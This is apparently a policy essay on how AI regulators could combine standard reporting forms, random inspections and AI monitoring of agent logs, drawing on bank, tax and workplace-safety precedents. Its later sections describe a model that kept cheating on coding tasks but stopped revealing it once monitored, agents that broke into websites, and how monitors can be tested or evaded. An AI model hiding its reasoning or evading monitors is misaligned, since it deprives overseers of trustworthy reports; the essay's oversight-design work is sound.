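The simulated companies could also avoid detection by supplying less evidence. Suppose a company reports a score of 40%. If it tested 1,000 cases, chance alone could put the figure about 3 points off, so an auditor would notice an error of 5 points. With 100 cases, chance could account for nearly 10 points, and the same error would pass. Random dates don't help, because even an auditor who examines the report has no grounds to object. To counter this, Burnat and Davidson flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases. A capability or safeguard field therefore needs a minimum number of attempts.

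Random visits work partly because companies expect them, so a regulator has to keep making them. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that each missed audit makes a company think it more likely that the inspector lacks the capacity to act. After enough missed audits, every company in the model that weighs the odds will break the rules, even if the inspectors are working as hard as they can. One clean audit can sometimes interrupt this process. An AI regulator could therefore publish how many random visits it made each year, including those that found nothing, while keeping the dates and the companies secret.

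Tax authorities face the same question on a larger scale. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of how to select US tax returns for audit, gives every part of the population some chance of selection, because people who know they won't be audited may stop complying. It also notes that the evidence on whether audits deter noncompliance is mixed.

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, already combines the two kinds of visit. Employers report injuries to it on a standard form. Under its *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), OSHA lists for inspection workplaces with high injury rates and those whose rates were at least twice the national average in 2022 and rose throughout 2021 to 2023. It also inspects a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates, to check whether their figures are reliable, and another of employers that sent no form, so that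 they can't avoid inspection by not filing. Between April 2023 and December 2024, the programme led to 652 inspections, which found more violations per visit than OSHA's other planned inspections outside construction, but about the same number of serious ones.

OSHA chooses among thousands of workplaces, but an AI regulator would have perhaps six companies and would visit them all anyway. Random selection would therefore matter less for choosing a company than for choosing which week, model version or release decision to inspect.

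Some inspection triggers come from complaints rather than the reporting form. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems in several industries, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's drug surveillance selects targets partly through complaints, and cites research in which complaints predicted how firms did at later inspections. Nuclear regulators also treat a rise in workers' complaints as a warning. A complaint from inside the company is harder to game than a field on the form, because the people who would have to keep quiet are not the people who fill in the form.

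### Putting open questions inside a fixed format

Officials can leave room for unexpected answers by including narrative fields on the form, where every company answers the same question in its own words. Kolt and colleagues combine narrative and short-answer fields in their sample templates. For cyber risks, a developer would answer yes or no on whether it intends a model for offensive operations, and would justify in writing its use of any software with known vulnerabilities. It would also describe occasions when its security and review procedures failed or staff did not apply them, including near misses.

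Questions about a particular event are better than general ones. "Describe the last time someone overrode a safety procedure, and who approved it" calls for a date and a name, which an inspector can check, while "Describe your approach to safety" will get text written by a lawyer, and probably the same text next quarter. If a company with thousands of employees leaves the field blank, officials have a good reason to visit.

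Narrative answers cannot be added up or used to rank companies, and they need a skilled reader. Companies may also withhold what matters. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, Khan (2026) points out that the developer would both write the report and decide what to redact, while the annual audit would not check whether the report was complete. She suggests that companies file an unredacted version confidentially with the regulator and that someone settle disputes over redactions in the public one.

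Inspections can have a similar structure. Under a standard protocol, every team would begin with the same tasks, such as matching the server logs to the inventory, tracing one compute total and reconstructing one release decision. Officials could then compare results across companies and inspectors. After these tasks, the team would have several days with no set agenda to investigate anything that looked strange. In Brundage and colleagues' design, auditors follow standard steps for gathering and analysing evidence but choose their own methods, and can widen the scope when something new comes up. They record enough for another team to repeat the work.

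Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors write down their questions and criteria before seeing any results, so that they can't adjust the standard to fit the answer. This suits the fixed tasks but would defeat the purpose of the open days, when inspectors don't yet know the question. Inspectors could still record each new line of inquiry as they began it, which would show whether a team had dropped an awkward question partway through.

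### How much should officials believe an inspection?

An auditor who spends three weeks with one model and one who spends a year inside the company may both report finding no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on such a report.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
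| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, and a few documents about it | Undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Compute records, sample logs, past decisions, and staff from several teams | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Anything they ask for, including major decisions as managers make them | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
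| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware, and staff interviewed at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

For several indicators, an AAL-1 audit adds little to a good template. Auditors at that level take a company's statements largely at face value, including those about its computing, and may never hear of a model used only by staff. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors compare written procedures with what people in different departments describe, and so the lowest at which officials can learn much about culture or decisions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. METR's review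 of Anthropic that autumn, which drew on internal data and staff interviews, had some of the access AAL-2 requires but covered only one question.

The template could include a field beside each entry where the company states who last checked it, when, and at which assurance level. An official who saw "AAL-1, eleven months ago" next to the inventory would know not to rely on it much.

### Who should file, and who should look?

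Proposals for frontier AI disagree more about who should gather the facts than about which facts matter. Wills would leave the most to officials' judgement. He argues that detailed rules would soon go out of date and that many of the worst risks are still speculative, so the government should build expertise now and be ready to intervene later. Supervisors could also pass good safety practices from one developer to another. The drawbacks of this flexibility are that companies may not know how to comply and that supervisors may gradually widen their remit.

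Supervisors with broad discretion would still have to read a lot of forms. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills, notes that supervisors of large banks spend most of their time on daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports from the banks. It proposes a permanent team for each AI developer. The team would start with the company's own risk management and investigate further when something looked wrong, for instance by trying to repeat a surprising safety test. The essay says this would be very expensive and makes sense only because so few companies work at the frontier.

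Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) put more weight on defined filings. In August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposed that the government examine every covered developer from the start, testing its models and inspecting its safety practices. The two checks complement each other because tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold while the company did nothing, and inspections can show that the company never ran the tests. Incident reports and whistleblowers could prompt extra examinations.

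Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and report any major change within four business days. ARI copied this schedule from listed companies' reports to US securities regulators. It wants measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing used for work AI does on its own and the share of AI output that a person examines. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work AI replaces, would only supplement these.

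The share of output examined is a weak indicator on its own, because reviewers can keep examining the same share while paying less attention to each item. ARI would therefore also have companies report whether supervisors' workload still allows them to check the output properly. That is a sensible question, but only an inspector could test the answer. ARI would not penalize a company for a truthful filing alone, which reduces the temptation to misreport the figures.

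ARI and the supporters of licensed private verifiers disagree about who should inspect. Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, private organizations would do much of the checking, and OpenAI's blueprint would have the government certify private assessors. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, because governments may lack the expertise and speed, and because several competing organizations would bring different methods. Khan replies that private assessors are useful when officials have too many assessments to handle, but there are roughly five frontier developers. She thinks government assessors might be faster to set up and harder to capture, since the company would not be paying them. She accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors would be reasonable if the number of models grows.

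ARI also thinks a growing workload is the most likely reason private verifiers would be needed, but the government would do all the examinations at first. Once a designated official had certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough accredited verifiers for a type of risk, the government would examine each developer alongside a verifier the developer had chosen. Later, two verifiers would do most of the work, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, which would also give officials a running measure of how consistently the verifiers judge. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. The government would always do some examinations itself and would never delegate the decision on whether a company's safety framework is good enough.

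Because there are so few companies, the case for starting with government inspectors looks stronger, provided the government can hire them. If it can't, private verifiers would have to come from the same small pool of experts, and a regulator that could not inspect a developer would also struggle to judge a verifier's work.

Kolt and colleagues address who should read the reports, which most of the other proposals do not. They would send details of training runs and models under development only to governments. Evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. Officials could remove the company's name first. A flaw at one company could then prompt the others to check for it, as cracks at the Oconee reactor prompted checks at Davis-Besse. Kolt and colleagues concede that rivals may guess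 which company a report describes, and with six developers, rivals would usually guess correctly.

### What does broad access cost the companies?

Developers can reasonably object that an inspector who may look anywhere will eventually see valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and that auditors who work for several companies could carry information between them. Kolt and colleagues add that developers may test less rigorously if they must disclose the results by law, and would protect companies from some legal liability for what they report. ARI would refuse any immunity under other laws, so companies would have different incentives to report candidly under the two proposals.

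Officials can give up some access with little loss to supervision. The essay on continuous supervision considers training algorithms unlikely to interest supervisors, although they are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors could do without them unless a particular inquiry required them. Secure rooms would protect much of the other sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues also describe software that lets auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but its creators have tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

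The staff time that inspections take matters more than the money, because the people who can answer an inspector's questions are often the ones a company needs for its own safety work. Even several million dollars a year is a small share of what a frontier developer spends. In the invented example, half of the triggered visits went to companies with nothing to hide, as would four in five random visits.

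Random visits should therefore be short. An inspector could take two days to complete the fixed tasks on one randomly chosen model, and continue only if something did not match. Most proposals make little use of such visits. ARI relies on scheduled reviews and for-cause examinations, and Brundage and colleagues list regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, which is not yet feasible. An unannounced check of a server log against an inventory does not need the advanced technology that AAL-4 still lacks, so a regulator could start these checks with its first template.

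## What moves the line as AI development changes?

Officials will design their first template around how companies develop AI at the time, and some of its fields will stop being useful within a year or two. Companies will also later be able to use a form to report some facts that only an inspector can find in 2026.

A fact can usually be reported on a standard form once people agree how to measure it. Frontier AI has little such agreement so far. Ziosi and colleagues write that most AI risk-management standards predate frontier models. They separate problems where the science is unsettled from problems where companies don't follow practices everyone agrees on. A regulator can add a field about an agreed practice now, because officials know what a good answer looks like. A field about a scientific dispute would only lock in one side's method. Khan similarly worries that the comparable reports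 and audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that nobody has worked out yet.

Automation also helps, because the detailed logs that AI agents leave give officials more to count.

Other changes move some indicators back to inspectors' judgment. Compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, and models soon solve every task in a fixed test. It is also becoming less clear what to count as one unit. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*), the company could have counted one incident or one for each agent.

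A vague or copied answer in a filing's narrative field used to suggest that the company had not thought about the question. A language model with access to the company's files can now write a detailed account of a near miss in seconds, even if no one there has learned from it. Officials will learn little from how well an answer is written, so they will have to ask for names, dates and documents, and sometimes phone the people named.

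AI could make some standard fields unnecessary by lowering the cost of interpreting free-form accounts. The hypothetical regulator's $1.2 million definition paid for itself after 24 filings because it cut the cost of handling each one from $60,000 to $10,000. If an expert using AI could interpret a free-form account for $20,000, the definition would save only $10,000 per filing and need 120 filings to pay for itself. Six companies filing quarterly would take five years to reach that number, and the definition would probably be obsolete by then.

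### How bank regulators gave up on banks' own models

Banks can lose money through fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and clerical mistakes. Regulators call this operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agrees minimum capital standards, which its members then write into national law. In 2004, its Basel II standards set a separate capital requirement for operational risk. A bank could hold capital equal to 15% of its average gross income or, with its supervisor's approval, calculate the requirement with its own model.

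The model had to estimate the annual loss that a bank would exceed in only one year in a thousand. Banks needed only five years of their own loss records, too little for such an estimate, so they added other banks' losses, disaster scenarios and managers' opinions of their own controls. Supervisors examined the models, but two competent teams could choose different scenarios or statistical curves and get very different answers.

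In March 2016 the committee proposed to abolish the models. It blamed their complexity and the wide range of methods, which made banks' capital hard to compare and weakened confidence in the published ratios. The reforms of December 2017 put a single formula in their place:

capital = size component × loss multiplier

The size component depends on a measure of the bank's income and activity. It is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount from there to €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with a measure of €10 billion therefore has a component of €1.47 billion. The multiplier compares this with 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years:

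multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average loss / size component)^0.8)

If the example bank lost €98 million a year, the two amounts would be equal and the multiplier would be 1. If it lost twice as much, the multiplier would be about 1.24 and its capital requirement would rise to €1.82 billion.

The formula made banks comparable but left out risks that had not yet caused losses. A bank that discovered a dangerous weakness in its payment system could have included it as a scenario in its own model, but the formula doesn't count the weakness until it costs the bank money. Gareth Peters and colleagues also objected, in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in 2016, that the committee's first version of the formula would make capital unstable and respond poorly to risk. Nobody can say whether the banks' models would have done better, because the losses they were meant to predict are so rare.

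The European Union, Australia and Britain have since simplified the formula further by fixing the multiplier at 1, so a bank's past losses don't affect the result. Australia switched by January 2023, the European Union has applied its version since January 2025, and Britain has set a start date of 1 January 2027. American agencies proposed their own version in July 2023 but, after strong opposition from banks, said in September 2024 that they would rewrite it. The 2007 rule it was meant to replace requires the largest American banks to use their own models.

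Bank regulators moved operational risk to a formula because they distrusted the range of answers from banks' own models, although nobody had found a better measure. Supervisors still examine how banks control these risks and can demand extra capital. The July FRONTIER text could create the same problem in AI. Each verification organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods for a government official to approve, as banks once did with their models, so two organizations could reach different verdicts on the same developer. A shared set of test cases would reveal such disagreements in the first year, whereas Europe took two decades to abandon its banks' models.

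### What could AI count in the logs?

Ordinary software can extract some facts from an agent's log without interpretation, such as how many actions agents took without human approval, which model versions ran, how often an agent contacted an outside system, and how long a person took to approve each request. Approval times are especially useful because an engineer who approves 40 requests in a row, each within three seconds, is probably not reading them. Companies could report these figures on a standard form as soon as they agree on what to log.

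Other facts, such as whether an agent meant to evade its controls, can be judged only by reading the record of what it did, and no company has enough staff to read everything its agents do. An AI monitor can read it all and count the cases it finds. It can also check documents to see, for example, whether anyone replied to a written objection before a release, so part of the quality of decisions could be measured by counting.

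The number still depends on the monitor. Suppose agents run a million sessions in a quarter and attempt subversion in 50 of them. The company could use either of two monitors.

| | Older monitor | Newer monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempts caught | 40 | 45 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 500 |
| Sessions flagged | 1,040 | 545 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4% | 8% |

A company that replaced the older monitor would report about half as many flagged sessions, even if its agents behaved the same and the new monitor caught more of the real attempts. The form should therefore include the monitor's version and the number of flags a person confirmed. At 20 minutes each, checking the older monitor's flags would take one reviewer almost nine weeks. Whenever a company changes monitors, it should also run both on the same quarter's logs, so that officials can distinguish a change in the agents from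 a change in the counting.

### Who checks the monitor?

Reading a random sample of the sessions that the monitor passed is nearly useless for catching rare events. The older monitor missed ten attempts among roughly a million sessions, so a person who read 1,000 unflagged sessions would have about a 1% chance of finding a missed attempt.

Inspectors can learn more by inserting, for example, 100 records of staged subversion into the logs, without telling the company which they are, and counting how many the monitor flags. Even if it flags all 100, it could still be missing about 3% of such cases, and it could miss many more real attempts if they look different from the staged ones. Inspectors should therefore choose the cases themselves and base some of them on attempts found at other companies.

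Inspectors also have to check the logs. Filing a daily hash of them with the regulator would expose later edits, but not activity that the company's software never recorded. And if the monitor and the agents are versions of the same model, they may share blind spots.

There is fairly good evidence that monitors can work and that companies can easily make them ineffective. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of certain tricks when it could read the other model's written reasoning, compared with about 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then penalized the model in training whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A regulator that fined companies for flagged sessions would give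 them a reason to train their models to avoid flags in the same way, perhaps without meaning to hide anything.

The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Irwin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models, and that employees were "deeply concerned". Outside testers examined OpenAI's monitoring that autumn and found gaps.

Even a working monitor does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will learn what it finds. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. The public learned of this in September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet.

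Chan and colleagues compare automated oversight to high-level programming languages, which let people write complicated software without reading the underlying machine code. Programmers can ignore the machine code because compilers, which translate programs into it, very rarely make mistakes. AI monitors have not been shown to be that reliable, so for now a regulator could use their counts to choose which sessions an inspector reads, but should not base penalties on those counts.

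Pressure to measure human oversight by counting approvals may come soon. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let officials require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and a count of human approvals would be the easiest way to specify a level. A company could then meet the requirement by having agents send people many trivial requests.

### Expiry dates and pilot fields

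Under the US Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House budget office approves a government form for at most three years, and the agency has to invite public comment before renewing it. Most facts about AI go out of date sooner than that. A regulator could instead give each field its own expiry date, perhaps 12 months ahead for capability tests and three years ahead for the name of the person who maintains the model inventory. The field would lapse on that date unless officials justified keeping it.

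Frequent expiry breaks up trend data, however, and Cole and Gunther's bank-failure model depended on years of unchanged filings. When a definition changes, companies should report the old and new versions side by side for at least two quarters. A field that is easy to report can also stay on the form after officials stop relying on it. Similarly, the Basel reforms require large banks to publish ten years of losses even in countries that leave those losses out of the capital calculation.

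A new field could begin as a pilot lasting two or three quarters. Companies would fill it in without facing consequences for their answers, and inspectors would compare a few answers with the underlying records. This would expose unclear definitions early. It would not show whether the field stays valid once the answers have consequences, because companies have no reason to distort a pilot. Officials should therefore check the field again a year after those consequences begin.

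The best ideas for pilots will probably come from inspections. Suppose an inspector notices that engineers at one developer approve most of their agents' requests within seconds. The regulator asks the other five developers how long their approvals take. Three have the same habit, so the next template includes a pilot field for the share of requests approved in under ten seconds. The field is useful for a year. Then one company adds a ten-second delay to the approval button, and its reported share drops to zero even though its engineers read no more than before. Inspectors then have to check again whether anyone reads the requests.

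Without a limit, this process would lengthen the template every year. Staff would spend more of their time on listed topics, a problem Tarullo describes in bank supervision. A cap on the number of fields would force officials to drop a weak one whenever they added another.

### What would the FRONTIER Act review?

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives schedules some reviews, but none for the provision that lets officials set the format of companies' reports, although the fields on a form may go out of date faster than anything else in the bill. Officials would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and would then review them at least once a year. They would also review the compute and financial thresholds that decide which companies the law covers, at least once every two years, and publish their reasons. A verification organization would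 have to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and would lose its licence if officials found that those methods had become obsolete.

The bill would also let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though it requires them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If the computing needed for a given skill keeps halving every eight months, it will fall eightfold between one review and the next. An upward-only rule reassures small companies that the law will not expand to cover them, and inflation is a fair reason to raise the financial thresholds. But Congress should let officials move the compute threshold in both directions.

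States could test fields that federal officials had not thought of, but the July version of the bill would have discouraged this. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so California could test a standard first page for its internal-use summaries, and Congress could copy it if it worked. The review provisions may also have changed, since Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July text, is not formally on the new bill.

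### When should a field move?

If all six developers start reporting nearly the same value for an indicator, officials should find out why before treating it as progress. The companies may all have improved, or they may have learned which answer avoids follow-up questions. Either way, the indicator no longer helps officials choose where to look, and they should consider dropping it or sending inspectors to check the answers.

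When developers are all describing the same facts, such as a written incident or a hypothetical training run, falling variation in their answers shows that the definition is becoming ready for a template. The Basel Committee ran a similar exercise in 2013, when it had 32 large banks assess the same set of borrowers. The banks' assessments differed enough to move a reported capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark, though most banks were within one.

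Surprises found by inspectors, especially at companies whose filings looked clean, are a sign in the other direction. Regulators will never have many to count, so they shouldn't wait for a statistical pattern. If random visits find a serious hidden problem in two filings out of eight, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 65%. After each surprise, regulators should ask whether a field contained a false answer, which calls for more checking of that field, or whether no field covered the problem, which may call for a new one.

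Some judgments that inspectors grade can also become standardized fields. Suppose two inspectors separately grade how well a company responded to internal objections, and their agreement on the same 50 case files, measured by kappa, rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over two years. They have probably learned to look for the same things, and a regulator could try turning those things into questions that companies answer themselves. The inspectors must be independent, because two copies of one AI model would agree almost perfectly from the start, even on cases they both got wrong. People can also reach agreement by narrowing the question to its easy part, so a senior inspector should check that files which used to worry the team still get bad grades.
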